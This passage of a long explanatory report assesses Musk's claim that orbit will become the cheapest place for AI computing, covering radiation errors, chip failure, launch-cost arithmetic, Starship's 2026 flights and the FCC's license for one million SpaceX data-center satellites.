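The estimate isn't specific to high-bandwidth memory, so the real rate could be very different. Error-correcting codes, which store extra bits to find and repair mistakes, can fix isolated flips. They help less when one particle flips several bits at once, which happens more often as transistors shrink. Errors in the calculating circuits are harder to catch than errors in memory. An error can crash a chip, forcing a restart, or make it produce a wrong answer.

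*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced such errors while language models were running and found that the effect depends on the model's design and size and on the difficulty of the task. Operators could run important calculations twice and compare the results, but that would halve the satellite's useful output. Nvidia says Kyber Galaxy can recover from flipped bits, but has not said how often it would have to stop to do so.

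Solar storms could force longer interruptions. *Safe-NEureka* cites rates millions of times above normal in much higher orbits during extreme events. Earth's magnetic field protects low satellites better, but it shields them least near the poles, and a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes near a pole about every 50 minutes.

### Repair and lifetime

Technicians in a ground data center replace failed chips, cables and pumps every day. Nobody could do this economically for thousands of satellites, so each one would lose capacity as parts failed. If 5% of the working chips failed each year, 77% would still work after five years, and the satellite would have delivered about 12% less computing over that time than one without failures. An operator could tolerate that loss, but the failure of a shared part, such as the main power supply or the cooling system, would be worse because it could disable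 all 72 chips at once.

Better chips may make satellites obsolete before they fail. If AI computing capacity per watt improves by about a third a year, as estimated earlier, new chips would do about four times as much work per watt after five years. The owner of a data center on the ground can replace the old chips and keep the building, grid connection and cooling system, but a satellite's panels and radiators can be used only with the chips launched with them. Tech Times describes AI1's computing section as interchangeable, but this means SpaceX can fit another company's chips before launch.

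Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, an analysis for a satellite-industry newsletter, argues that launch capacity, cooling and chip life would allow a pilot fleet at most. Canales previously worked at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's license. The arithmetic doesn't rule out cooling a much larger fleet, since each satellite sheds its own heat. The objection about chip life is stronger, because SpaceX would have to replace whole satellites about as often as its competitors replace chips.

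### Which AI work suits separate satellites

Inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests, suits satellites best. The 72 chips in Kyber Galaxy work as a single system with enough memory for very large models, so one satellite could answer a request without help from another. Text takes up little bandwidth. At the speed of light, a 10,000-kilometer route through Starlink would add only about 33 milliseconds each way, which is small compared with the several seconds people often wait for an AI model to finish an answer. Requests with hours of video would be less suitable because the satellite would have to receive all of it first.

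Training a large model is much harder in orbit. Tens of thousands of chips have to exchange results continually as they adjust the model, and the slowest link can hold up all the others. The 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 would fill about 3,000 satellites at 72 chips each. Beals estimates that for training, the links between satellites would have to carry tens of terabits a second, and each receiver would need thousands of times more light than is typical for long-range links.

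Google's solution is to fly the satellites very close together. The light a receiver collects falls with the square of the distance, so satellites 50 times closer receive 2,500 times as much. Google modeled a cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of one kilometer and neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. It found that the satellites would probably need only modest course corrections. In a laboratory test, one pair of transceivers carried 0.8 terabits a second in each direction, so a link of 20 terabits a second would need about 25 such pairs.

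SpaceX has described no comparable formation for Starmind. Its satellites would use lasers to connect to one another and to Starlink. Those links are enough for inference but probably not for training the largest models. This narrows Musk's claim that space will be the cheapest place to put AI, though less than it might seem. Inference demand is growing quickly, and Nvidia says the use of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, rose more than 35-fold in 2026. Satellites could also do some training steps in which a model generates many separate answers, and send the answers back.

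The most convincing use is processing data that satellites collect. A satellite that photographs a flood could identify the flooded streets and send down a small map instead of every image. According to GeekRadar, the European Space Agency's Φsat-2 satellite already does something similar by picking out images spoiled by clouds. This work saves bandwidth and time regardless of the price of electricity on Earth, but it needs far less than the gigawatts of computing SpaceX has in mind.

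### What has flown so far

In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100, a chip designed for ground data centers. SoftwareSeni's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Space-1* gives the satellite's mass as 59 kilograms and quotes Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, calling the H100 "probably not the best chip for space". Johnston wanted to prove that a leading ground chip could run in space, and Starcloud used the H100 to run an existing language model and train a very small one. An H100 draws at most about 0.7 kilowatts, so the satellite had to shed less than 1% of the heat that AI1 would.

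China has put more satellites into service, with less powerful chips. In May 2025, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 satellites that process images in orbit and share data by laser. Together they can perform about 5 quadrillion operations a second. Nvidia's peak rating for a single Kyber Galaxy is about 700 times higher, although the two figures are based on different number formats. The Chinese satellites showed that a group can share processing work in orbit, but did not show that a group can run large models for customers on the ground.

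Google has so far reported only ground tests and simulations for its satellite project, Suncatcher. Google and the satellite company Planet plan to launch two prototypes by early 2027 to test the chips and the laser links in orbit. longform.social reports that Orbital, a Los Angeles startup, plans to launch a test satellite with Nvidia chips in April 2027, for inference rather than training.

SpaceX has pushed back its schedule. In June 2026, it planned to launch two AI1 prototypes in early 2027. By late August, Musk expected the first Starmind satellite in the fourth quarter of 2027 and a larger deployment in 2028, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026). Nvidia is also aiming for 2027 with Kyber Galaxy but has given no firm delivery date. No uncrewed spacecraft has yet shed more than 100 kilowatts of heat, as these satellites would at full power.

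## Whether orbit could be the cheapest place for AI within three years

Orbit is very unlikely to be the cheapest place to run AI by January 2029. Chips make up most of a data center's cost, and they cost the same wherever they run. Moving them to orbit can save money only on electricity and buildings, or by getting them running sooner, but SpaceX would have to pay for satellites and launches. Under favorable assumptions, orbit breaks even with the ground when a launch costs about $280 per kilogram, roughly a tenth of the figure SpaceX gives for its Falcon 9 rocket. Even free launches would make orbit only about 9% cheaper.

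### How the prediction changed

At Davos, Musk gave a range of two to three years, or January 2028 to January 2029. In February 2026 he repeated the prediction to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of Stripe. He put the deadline at "36 months or less", and probably closer to 30, according to Patel's transcript, *Elon Musk*. That moved the early end of the range from January to August 2028. Musk also strengthened the claim, predicting that space would be "by far" the cheapest place.

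SpaceX made a weaker claim to investors, stating in its June prospectus only that orbital data centers could "eventually" cost less than those on the ground, without giving a date. In an earlier draft, it warned that the plans "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasted this with Davos, where Musk called the idea a "no-brainer". The contrast is less damning than it looks, because US law requires companies to list their risks, and a long list protects them from lawsuits.

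The specific warnings are more informative. SpaceX told investors that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". It expected the computers to be hard to repair or upgrade in orbit, and the satellites to wear out before the computers inside them. SpaceX overstated one warning by writing that nobody had ever tried to operate AI computing in orbit. Starcloud had been running an Nvidia chip there since November 2025.

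### The cost of one kilowatt

The example below compares the cost of 1 kilowatt of computing on the ground and in orbit over five years. It leaves out interest, staff and profit, and rests on these assumptions:

- **Ground construction:** $30,000, within the range that Cape Fear Advisors estimate for SpaceX. Chips, servers and networking account for $22,500, and the building, cooling and electrical equipment for $7,500. The building outlasts three sets of chips, so only a third of its cost counts here.
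- **Electricity:** 1.2 kilowatts of supply for each kilowatt of computing, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.
- **Satellite:** $5,000 without the computer. SpaceX has published no figure. For a satellite like AI1, SpaceX's first design, this would be $750,000.
- **Mass:** 10 kilograms, from the prospectus's goal of over 100 kilowatts per ton.

Based on SpaceX's accounts, $30,000 per kilowatt may be too low. In the first half of 2026, the company invested $23.5 billion in AI and added 0.6 GW of nameplate compute, or about $39,000 per kilowatt. But some of that money probably paid for equipment that was not yet running.

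| Cost per kilowatt over five years | Ground | Orbit, launch at $2,700/kg | Orbit, $1,000/kg | Orbit, $270/kg | Orbit, $100/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $22,500 | $22,500 | $22,500 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| Building and cooling, or satellite | $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Electricity, or launch | $5,300 | $27,000 | $10,000 | $2,700 | $1,000 |
| Total if chips rarely fail | $30,300 | $54,500 | $37,500 | $30,200 | $28,500 |
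| Total if 5% fail each year | $30,300 | $62,100 | $42,800 | $34,400 | $32,500 |

The last two rows reflect a disagreement in the February interview. Patel asked how anyone would service chips in orbit, since they fail quite often during training. Musk replied that most faulty chips fail early, so SpaceX could find them by running every chip on the ground first. If he is right, the first total applies. The last row adds about 14% to the cost of orbit to make up for the 12% of computing that satellites would lose at the 5% failure rate. The ground cost stays the same because technicians can replace failed parts there.

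If launches cost $100 per kilogram, a very low price, and chips rarely failed, running AI in orbit would be 6% cheaper than on the ground. If 5% of chips failed each year, orbit would cost more even with free launches.

Patel had raised this problem at the start of the interview, saying that energy was only 10% to 15% of the cost of owning a data center and that chips were most of the rest. (Electricity's share is 17% in the example, partly because the example leaves out some costs.) Musk didn't dispute the figures but repeated his Davos argument that electricity was too scarce. Scarcity may be a good reason to build in orbit, but that is a different claim from orbit being cheapest.

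Musk also argued that solar power would be ten times cheaper in space, counting the savings on batteries. He said Chinese solar cells cost 25 to 30 cents a watt. At that price, the cells for a kilowatt of computing in orbit would cost about $300, or 1% of the total cost.

Other assumptions matter more. This table shows the launch price at which orbit and ground would cost the same. "None" means that orbit would cost more even if launches were free.

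| Assumption changed | Break-even if chips rarely fail | Break-even if 5% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $280/kg | None |
| Satellite weighs 14 kg per kilowatt, like AI1 | $200/kg | None |
| Satellite costs $10,000 per kilowatt | None | None |
| Building is used for only one set of chips | $780/kg | $350/kg |
| Electricity costs 30 cents | $1,330/kg | $830/kg |

The price of the satellite therefore matters as much as the price of the launch, though it gets much less attention. SpaceX has an advantage because it already mass-produces Starlink satellites. But $5,000 per kilowatt has to cover the panels, radiators, pumps, lasers, thrusters and assembly, and no company has built a satellite with this much power.

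Orbit is most competitive where electricity on the ground is expensive. A company that could get power only at 30 cents a kilowatt-hour might find orbit cheaper at launch prices of around $1,000 per kilogram. But to be the cheapest place for AI, orbit would also have to cost less than ground sites with cheaper electricity.

### Why reusing both stages lowers the price

Starship has two stages. The lower one, the Super Heavy booster, pushes the rocket through the thick part of the atmosphere, separates after a few minutes and flies back. The upper stage, also called Starship, carries the cargo to orbit. It is harder to recover because it returns at about 28,000 kilometers an hour and needs a heat shield. Falcon 9 reuses its booster but loses its upper stage on every flight, which Musk compared at Davos to throwing away a small or medium-sized jet.

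Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a booster costs $60 million, a ship $40 million, and fuel and launch operations $5 million per flight. Each flight carries 100 tonnes, the amount SpaceX designed the current version to lift when it recovers both stages.

| How SpaceX uses the rocket | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Throws both stages away | $105 million | $1,050 |
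| Flies each booster 20 times, throws ships away | $48 million | $480 |
| Flies both stages 20 times | $10 million | $100 |
| Flies both stages 100 times | $6 million | $60 |

Reusing the ship as well as the booster cuts the cost by almost four-fifths. After about 20 flights, further reuse saves little because fuel and operations make up half the cost. The savings depend on the example's assumption of no repairs between flights. NASA flew each space shuttle orbiter many times, but crews needed months to prepare it for the next flight, and launches never became cheap.

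Musk told Fink at Davos that full reusability would cut the cost of reaching space "by a factor of 100", to under $100 a pound. On SpaceX's August 2026 earnings call, finance chief Bret Johnsen gave a smaller reduction of ten times compared with Falcon 9. The two claims are closer than they look because their starting points differ. According to its prospectus, SpaceX aims for a cut of at least 99% from the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. The prospectus lists Falcon 9 at $2,700 per kilogram, a figure from 2010.

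| Target | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Prospectus: 99% below the historical average | $185 |
| Musk at Davos: under $100 a pound | under $220 |
| Johnsen: a tenth of Falcon 9 | $270 |
| A hundredth of Falcon 9 | $27 |

The first three are similar, and all would bring orbit close to break-even in the example. Musk's factor of 100 makes sense only when compared with the old average, because a hundredth of the Falcon 9 price would leave $2.7 million to pay for an entire Starship launch. Johnsen may have meant the cost of a whole launch, not a kilogram. If so, the price per kilogram would fall further, because he also expected Starship to carry four times as much.

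Flight rate matters as much as reuse. SpaceX spent $3.0 billion on Starship research and development in 2025. If launch pads, factories and engineers continue to cost that much each year, they would add about $580 per kilogram at one full flight a week, or about $80 at one a day. Including the $100 per kilogram from the reuse example, SpaceX would need about 170 full flights a year to reach the $280 break-even price, as many launches as it made with all its rockets in 2025.

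AI satellites need cheap launches, but launches become cheap only if there is enough cargo to fill a flight every couple of days. SpaceX's communications satellites could provide some of that demand. The company wants 100,000 of its new Starlink V3 satellites, according to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026). At 60 per launch, they would fill nearly 1,700 flights.

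### Starship's flights in 2026

SpaceX had not shown full reusability by mid-November 2026, although it had come much closer. Version 3 of the rocket flew four times.

| Flight | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | May | First flight of version 3, followed by a mishap investigation |
| 13 | By early August | Tested Starlink V3 satellites; ship survived splashdown and floated |
| 14 | September 28 | First flight to orbit; released 26 satellites; both stages came down at sea |
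| 15 | November 13–14 | Released 26 satellites; launch tower caught the ship; booster exploded |

On Flight 14, one of the ship's six engines shut down early on the way up, according to SpaceX's account, reproduced in *SpaceX Report* (David, 2026). The other five burned longer to compensate. The ship reached orbit, but SpaceX brought it down early as a precaution.

On Flight 15, SpaceX tried to recover both stages for the first time. The ship circled the Earth 14 times, came back through the atmosphere after about 22 hours and settled between two mechanical arms on the launch tower in Texas. This was the first recovery of a Starship from orbit, according to CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket after fiery plunge* (2026). The company had caught boosters on three earlier flights, according to Boyle's *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's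 Sake* (2026).

This time the booster failed. SpaceX's Kate Tice said its engines shut down too soon and it destroyed itself after detecting that it was out of position, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026). Wall reports a low-fuel alarm. SpaceX was still investigating.

SpaceX officials said the catch demonstrated full reusability, Inquisitr reports, but reusing a rocket means flying it again. SpaceX had reflown boosters twice but had never reflown a ship, and it was unclear whether the captured one would fly again. The company had also never recovered both stages from the same launch. Unless it reflies a ship in the last weeks of December, Musk's hope of proving full reusability in 2026 will go unmet, though he has missed many other deadlines by much more.

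Falcon 9's history gives some idea of how quickly Starship could improve. SpaceX first landed a Falcon booster in December 2015 and first reflew one in 2017. It then took about eight years to reach 170 launches a year. Starship should improve faster, because SpaceX now knows how to run a reusable fleet and is building several launch pads. But to meet the January 2029 deadline, it would have to improve about four times as fast as Falcon 9 did, even though it is larger and has a stage that is harder to recover.

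Musk expects it to be faster still. On the August call, SpaceX said it planned to launch Flight 14 at the end of that month and might try to catch the ship, and Musk predicted at least one flight a day within about a year. Flight 14 took off four weeks late, SpaceX did not try to catch the ship, and the next flight came more than six weeks later.

Later targets require even more flights. Patel calculated that launching 100 GW a year would take about 10,000 flights, more than one an hour, and Musk agreed. Musk thought 20 or 30 ships might be enough if each flew every 30 hours. If a mission lasted as long as Flight 15, that schedule would leave less than eight hours to inspect the ship, load it, stack it on a booster and refuel it.

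At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the first gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes, about four and a half times the total mass SpaceX launched in 2025. Launching it would take 100 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each. Starship Flights 14 and 15 each carried less than half a full load, if a full load is 60 Starlink satellites.

Failures would also be expensive. A full Starship would carry 10 megawatts of computing, with about $225 million of chips and servers, and SpaceX doesn't usually insure its satellites or rockets. Losing one launch in 50 would add roughly $600 to the cost of each kilowatt, more than cutting the launch price from $270 to $220 per kilogram would save. The company also needs a waiver for each ship to fly back over land to its launch site, because standard US rules don't allow it.

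The two-year version of Musk's prediction conflicts with his schedule. He expects the first Starmind satellite in the last quarter of 2027, so by January 2028 SpaceX would have at most a few months' experience with a handful of satellites. The three-year version leaves about a year of larger deployments, during which SpaceX would have to make launches, satellites and repairs between flights all cheap.

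### What others estimate

Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates the cost of launching a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia chips. On a Falcon 9 at the list price of about $74 million, launch would cost $74,000 per chip, about twice the $30,000 to $40,000 price of an H100. At $100 per kilogram, which Space Insider gives as SpaceX's public target for Starship, launch would cost $1,600 per chip, which implies a mass of 16 kilograms per chip. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so this is about 12 kilograms per kilowatt, close to the figure in the prospectus.

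Google's researchers are optimistic about orbit but expect it to take much longer than Musk does. In his account of their satellite project, Beals wrote that launch prices might fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s if they keep declining as SpaceX gains experience. At that price, launching and running a data center in orbit could cost roughly as much per kilowatt each year as the energy for one on the ground. Google compared orbit with the energy bill alone, so its estimate is a reason to build prototypes, not a prediction that orbit will be much cheaper. The crossover would also come at least five years after the latest date Musk gave. Google has less reason than SpaceX to exaggerate because it doesn't sell launches, although it owns part of SpaceX.

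Some critics reject Musk's 36-month timetable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, gives the prediction a one-word answer, "No", and argues that flat electricity output is a policy choice, which governments could change. Goldman (2026), in *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*, also expects no early relief for AI's power problems.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea ridiculous under current conditions in February 2026. He cited the cost of launches compared with power on Earth and the difficulty of fixing a broken chip in space. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said the same month that it was not economical. Both compete with Musk and have invested heavily in data centers on the ground, so they are no more neutral than he is. But the cost example supports both of Altman's objections.

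### Whether speed matters more than price

The best argument for orbit is that it could be worth using even if it costs more. SpaceX told investors that orbital data centers could "accelerate time to power", letting it switch on the newest chips before its competitors. In August it said new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year. With such a fast payback, paying extra to start sooner can make sense, as it does with gas turbines on the ground.

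At the conservative rent used earlier, $12 billion a year per gigawatt, a kilowatt of computing earns $1,000 a month. The table shows how much sooner an orbital data center would have to start to earn back its extra cost if 5% of its chips failed each year.

| Launch price per kilogram | Extra cost of orbit per kilowatt | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2,700 | $31,800 | 32 months |
| $1,000 | $12,500 | 12–13 months |
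| $270 | $4,100 | 4 months |
| $100 | $2,200 | 2 months |

At Johnsen's target price, a four-month head start would be enough for orbit to make sense. Companies waiting years for a grid connection would gladly accept that. Even at $1,000 per kilogram, orbit could make sense for the owner of an empty building in Santa Clara. SpaceX expects to charge much higher rents than these, which would further shorten the head start needed.

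But SpaceX builds quickly on the ground too. It opened the first part of Colossus 2 in 91 days, and it can't get a satellite into orbit faster than that until it has a working factory, spare rockets and a regular launch schedule. High rents also depend on computing being scarce. If thousands of satellites and new data centers relieved the shortage, each month of head start would be worth less.

Musk kept returning to permits in the interview, so Patel suggested that space was "really a regulatory play". Patel calculated that a terawatt of solar power, twice what the United States uses, would take about 1% of the country's land. Musk answered that nobody could get permits to cover Nevada in panels. He may be right, and orbit does avoid local planning boards, neighbors and utilities. But states that want data centers can change their rules much faster than engineers can develop a rocket, and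 doing so would shrink orbit's advantage.

Musk's case is stronger over a longer period. The best sites on the ground will fill up first, and each new gigawatt may then cost more and take longer to connect. In orbit, each new gigawatt should cost about the same as the last, or less as factories improve. If demand for AI reaches hundreds of gigawatts a year, as Musk expects by 2031, orbit could become cheaper than the ground. This argument applies to the 2030s, when Google expects launch to become cheap enough.

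Speed also has no value if the chips already have somewhere to run. If SpaceX meets its goal of having more power than chips by the end of 2027, it will have powered buildings with room for more chips just as its first Starmind satellites are due to launch. It would then earn money sooner by installing its chips in those buildings than by launching them.

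## The US license for one million data-center satellites

On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave SpaceX permission to operate up to one million AI satellites. SpaceX needed the license because the FCC regulates American commercial satellites that use radio. The license removes a legal obstacle but is weak evidence that SpaceX will build Starmind. SpaceX can keep the license with only one working satellite by November 2033, and it still lacks permission to use the orbits where it proposed to put almost all of the satellites.

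### From application to approval

SpaceX applied for the license on January 30, 2026, eight days after Musk spoke in Davos. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) opened the plan to public comment five days later.

SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive several rules that stop companies from claiming frequencies they never use. One rule sets deadlines for deploying satellites, and another requires a bond that a company can lose if it misses those deadlines. A third has the FCC consider competing applications for the same frequencies together.

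Opponents had until March 6 to file. On March 11, with the application still pending, FCC chairman Brendan Carr publicly criticized Amazon, one of the objectors, for spending its time on petitions against companies that were launching thousands of satellites. SpaceX quoted the remark five days later in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). In July the FCC (2026) adopted new licensing rules with "bright-line criteria" for deciding when an application serves the public interest. Its Space Bureau then approved Starmind without a vote by the commissioners, so opponents can still ask them to review the decision.

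### What SpaceX got

EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) quotes the order's description of the decision as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part".

| | SpaceX's request | FCC's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Up to 1 million | Up to 1 million |
| Altitude | 500–2,000 km | Six bands between 500 and 1,002 km |
| Backup radio, satellite to ground | 18.3–19.3 gigahertz | 18.8–19.3 gigahertz |
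| Backup radio, ground to satellite | 28.6–29.1 gigahertz | 28.6–29.1 gigahertz |
| Deployment deadlines | None | Four, from 2033 to 2040 |
| Disposal without reentry | Allowed for some satellites | Deferred |

If a satellite's laser links fail, operators can use radio to track it, check its condition and send it commands. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, the license runs for 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in late 2027, as Musk plans, the license will expire about two years after the full network is due.

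The lower altitude limit cost SpaceX little, because the sample layout it gave the FCC in March already stopped at 1,002 kilometers. The debris conditions matter more. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two bands below 600 kilometers. The other four start at 686 kilometers or higher, and SpaceX must submit a final plan and get its license modified before using them. The March layout put every satellite at those heights:

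| Altitude | Type of orbit | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | Tilted 30° to the equator | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | Sun-synchronous | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | Tilted 30° to the equator | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | Sun-synchronous | 253,858 |

Sun-synchronous orbits, which keep a steady angle to the Sun, include the dawn-dusk orbit. But half the satellites in this layout would be in 30-degree orbits, which pass through Earth's shadow on every lap. They would be in the dark about 30% of the time, cutting their energy advantage over a ground panel from 5.4 times to about 3.8. They would need large batteries or have to stop computing in the dark.

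### What the deadlines require

One million satellites at 175 kilowatts each would have 175 GW of computing power, about a third of average US electricity use. A satellite counts toward a deadline only once it is operating in its assigned orbit.

| Deadline (November 25) | Satellites working | Computing power | Average added per year since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 175 kW | – |
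| 2035 | 100,000 | 17.5 GW | 50,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 87.5 GW | 133,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 175 GW | 250,000 |

Between 2035 and 2038, SpaceX would have to add 400,000 satellites, or 365 a day. If each weighs two tonnes, like SpaceX's first design, a full Starship could carry 50, so SpaceX would need more than seven flights a day. In the last two years, it would need nearly 14 flights a day.

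Those rates leave out replacements. If satellites last five years, every one working in November 2040 must have gone up after November 2035. SpaceX would therefore have to launch a full million in those five years, not 900,000. To keep the network at full size it would then have to continue at the same average rate:

- satellites: 1,000,000 ÷ 5 = 200,000 a year
- Starship flights: 200,000 ÷ 50 = 4,000 a year, or 11 a day
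- mass: 200,000 × 2 tonnes = 400,000 tonnes a year

Broadband Breakfast (2026) cites a European Space Agency count of 16,910 satellites in orbit when SpaceX applied. The full network would be 59 times as large, and every month SpaceX would have to replace nearly as many satellites as were in orbit then.

Chips would cost even more than launches. At the earlier figure of $22,500 per kilowatt for chips, servers and networking, equipping the satellites once would cost $3.9 trillion. If that were spread over five years, each year's spending would be almost twice Nvidia's current annual revenue from data centers.

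Musk's timetable is much faster than the FCC's. Launching 100 GW in 2029 would take about 570,000 satellites in one year, more than the license requires in total by 2038.

### Collisions and dead satellites

At 600 kilometers, the air is still dense enough to slow a dead satellite and bring it down, usually within years. At 1,000 kilometers, an ordinary satellite can stay up for centuries. Starmind satellites would probably fall sooner because their huge panels catch more air for their weight, but the panels also make them more likely to be hit.

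The FCC was already cautious about these altitudes. In January it authorized another 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000, and deferred the rest of the request. SatNews (2026) reports that SpaceX had intended the remaining 14,988 for orbits above 600 kilometers.

SpaceX told the FCC that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. That is a good record, but it comes mostly from Starlink's low orbits, where drag pulls failed satellites out of orbit, so it doesn't show how many would fail and stay up at 1,000 kilometers. If 1% of Starmind satellites failed there, each generation would leave 10,000 that nobody could steer. SpaceX plans to release new satellites at low altitude and check them before raising their orbits, which should catch early failures but not ones that happen years later.

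Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. SpaceX answered that its network would fill only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It got this figure by drawing a tube one kilometer wide around each orbit:

- orbits in the March layout: 1,544
- volume of each tube: about 36,000 cubic kilometers
- total: about 55 million of 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers, or 0.005%

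The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't measure collision risk, which depends on how often paths cross. The 30-degree and sun-synchronous bands in the layout overlap by 11 kilometers at two heights. Satellites there could cross at 8 to 13 kilometers a second, so SpaceX would have to separate their paths or time the crossings precisely. Each sun-synchronous ring would hold more than 11,000 satellites, about four kilometers apart. Working satellites could keep that distance safely, but one that lost control could drift toward its neighbors.

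SpaceX also pointed out that it had launched over 10,000 Starlink satellites without seriously restricting launch times. Starmind would be a hundred times larger than that. NASA asked for more detail on the orbits and deployment schedule so it could work out how to keep launch times available, and SpaceX promised to coordinate with the agency.

The FCC normally requires retired satellites to reenter the atmosphere within five years. SpaceX wants the option of leaving some in disposal orbits around Earth or sending them into orbit around the Sun. Spiraling out to a solar orbit on electric thrusters would take a total change in speed of about 7.4 kilometers a second, roughly 25 times what it takes to come down from 800 kilometers. With an exhaust speed of 25 kilometers a second, propellant would make up about a quarter of the satellite's mass. The FCC deferred the request, and SpaceX must justify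 any alternative to reentry before it launches those satellites.

### Pollution from reentry

Burning up old satellites prevents debris but puts metal into the upper atmosphere. At full size, Starmind would have about 400,000 tonnes of satellites reentering the atmosphere each year. Estimates of meteor dust range from roughly 5,000 to 50,000 tonnes a year, so the satellites would add at least eight times as much. Satellites also contain far more aluminum than meteor dust, and it forms oxide particles that may damage the ozone layer.

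Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, asked for a thorough technical review covering radio interference, the environmental effects of more launches and reentries, and the combined effect on astronomy. SpaceX acknowledged gaps in the science and offered to time some reentries so that researchers could measure them. It also offered to start with far fewer satellites than the maximum, which is sensible, but it did not say what result would make it stop.

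Other objectors wanted a formal environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) before approval. Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear (2026) addressed the act in *NEPA and SpaceX Orbital Data Centers*, written for the group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility. SpaceX replied that the act excludes decisions whose effects fall entirely outside the United States, and that other agencies already review launches. The first argument is strongest for satellites that stay in orbit and much weaker for reentry, because the resulting particles can spread through the air above the United States.

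### The night sky

Satellites reflect sunlight and leave bright streaks across telescope images. The American Astronomical Society objected that Starmind's satellites are larger than earlier ones and would stay lit longer because they fly higher. Near the equator, a satellite overhead at 1,000 kilometers stays in sunlight about half an hour later in the evening than one at 550 kilometers. On average, about 6% of satellites at Starmind's heights are above the horizon at any one place, so a full network of one million would put about 60,000 in the sky at once, though many would be low or in shadow.

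SpaceX aims to keep each satellite fainter than magnitude 7, slightly too dim for most people to see without binoculars, by shading or tilting its reflective parts. Astronomical organizations proposed that threshold, so meeting it would help, but a magnitude 7 object is still millions of times brighter than the faintest objects a large survey telescope can record.

Infrared telescopes have a separate problem because they can detect heat from the radiators, which dimming the reflected sunlight does not reduce. SpaceX said no widely accepted limits existed for this heat and offered to develop some with the National Science Foundation.

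The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, according to Marcia Smith. SpaceX's promises on brightness are therefore voluntary. The society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and argued that the FCC should consider effects on telescopes because no other licensing agency does.

### Objections from competitors

Amazon and Viasat, which operate communications satellites, argued that Starmind could interfere with their radio signals. The license largely addresses this concern by allowing SpaceX to use its frequencies only for backup and emergencies, and by requiring it to accept interference from others and stop any transmission that causes documented harm.

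Amazon also called the plan speculative and anticompetitive. SpaceX dismissed these claims as contradictory, arguing that a network that never launches can't shut out competitors. But both claims could be true, because a license for satellites that don't exist can still make rivals redesign their systems or discourage their investors. Amazon has a commercial interest in objecting, since it operates satellites and is a major owner of data centers on the ground. Its sister company Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in the license that SpaceX had no exclusive right to any orbit, and SpaceX said it had never claimed one.

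The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies, including SpaceX, that want to build data centers in orbit. Five are American, and by late November the FCC had approved only SpaceX. The FCC said it was still reviewing other proposals. One rival, Starcloud, already has an Nvidia chip in orbit. In *Major Legal Breakthrough & The "Smoking Gun" in Our Fight*, an update to a petition against Starmind, Stewart (2026) cited Starcloud to dispute SpaceX's claim that its system was unique and should skip the usual competitive process.

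### Why a license does not mean SpaceX will build the network

The FCC assigns frequencies, tries to prevent interference and sets deadlines so that companies don't hold frequencies they aren't using. Its licenses don't depend on whether a business will make money, so it did not have to decide whether Starship could fly 11 times a day or whether customers would pay for computing in orbit.

Asking for a million satellites also costs little compared with building them. A high limit saves SpaceX from applying again if the idea works, and it impresses investors even if the company never builds close to that many. Amazon has built far fewer satellites than its license allows, and in March Carr expected it to fall about 1,000 short of its next deadline.

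SpaceX shares rose only 1.3% on the day of the approval, according to EconoTimes, though investors may have expected the decision. Meeting the first deadline won't prove much, since SpaceX could do it with a single prototype launched six years later than Musk plans. The 2035 deadline is the first that would require a working industry, with 100,000 satellites in orbit carrying 17.5 GW of chips.

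## Terafab and Musk's argument that chips will become the limit

Two months after he told Davos that electricity was limiting AI, Musk announced a giant chip factory, Terafab, because the world's chip makers could not supply his companies. Both claims can be true, because if power limits data centers on the ground, moving them to orbit would remove that limit and leave chips as the next one. But Musk was already calling memory chips the limit in August 2026, more than a year before SpaceX's first Starmind satellite was due.

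### What Musk said, in order

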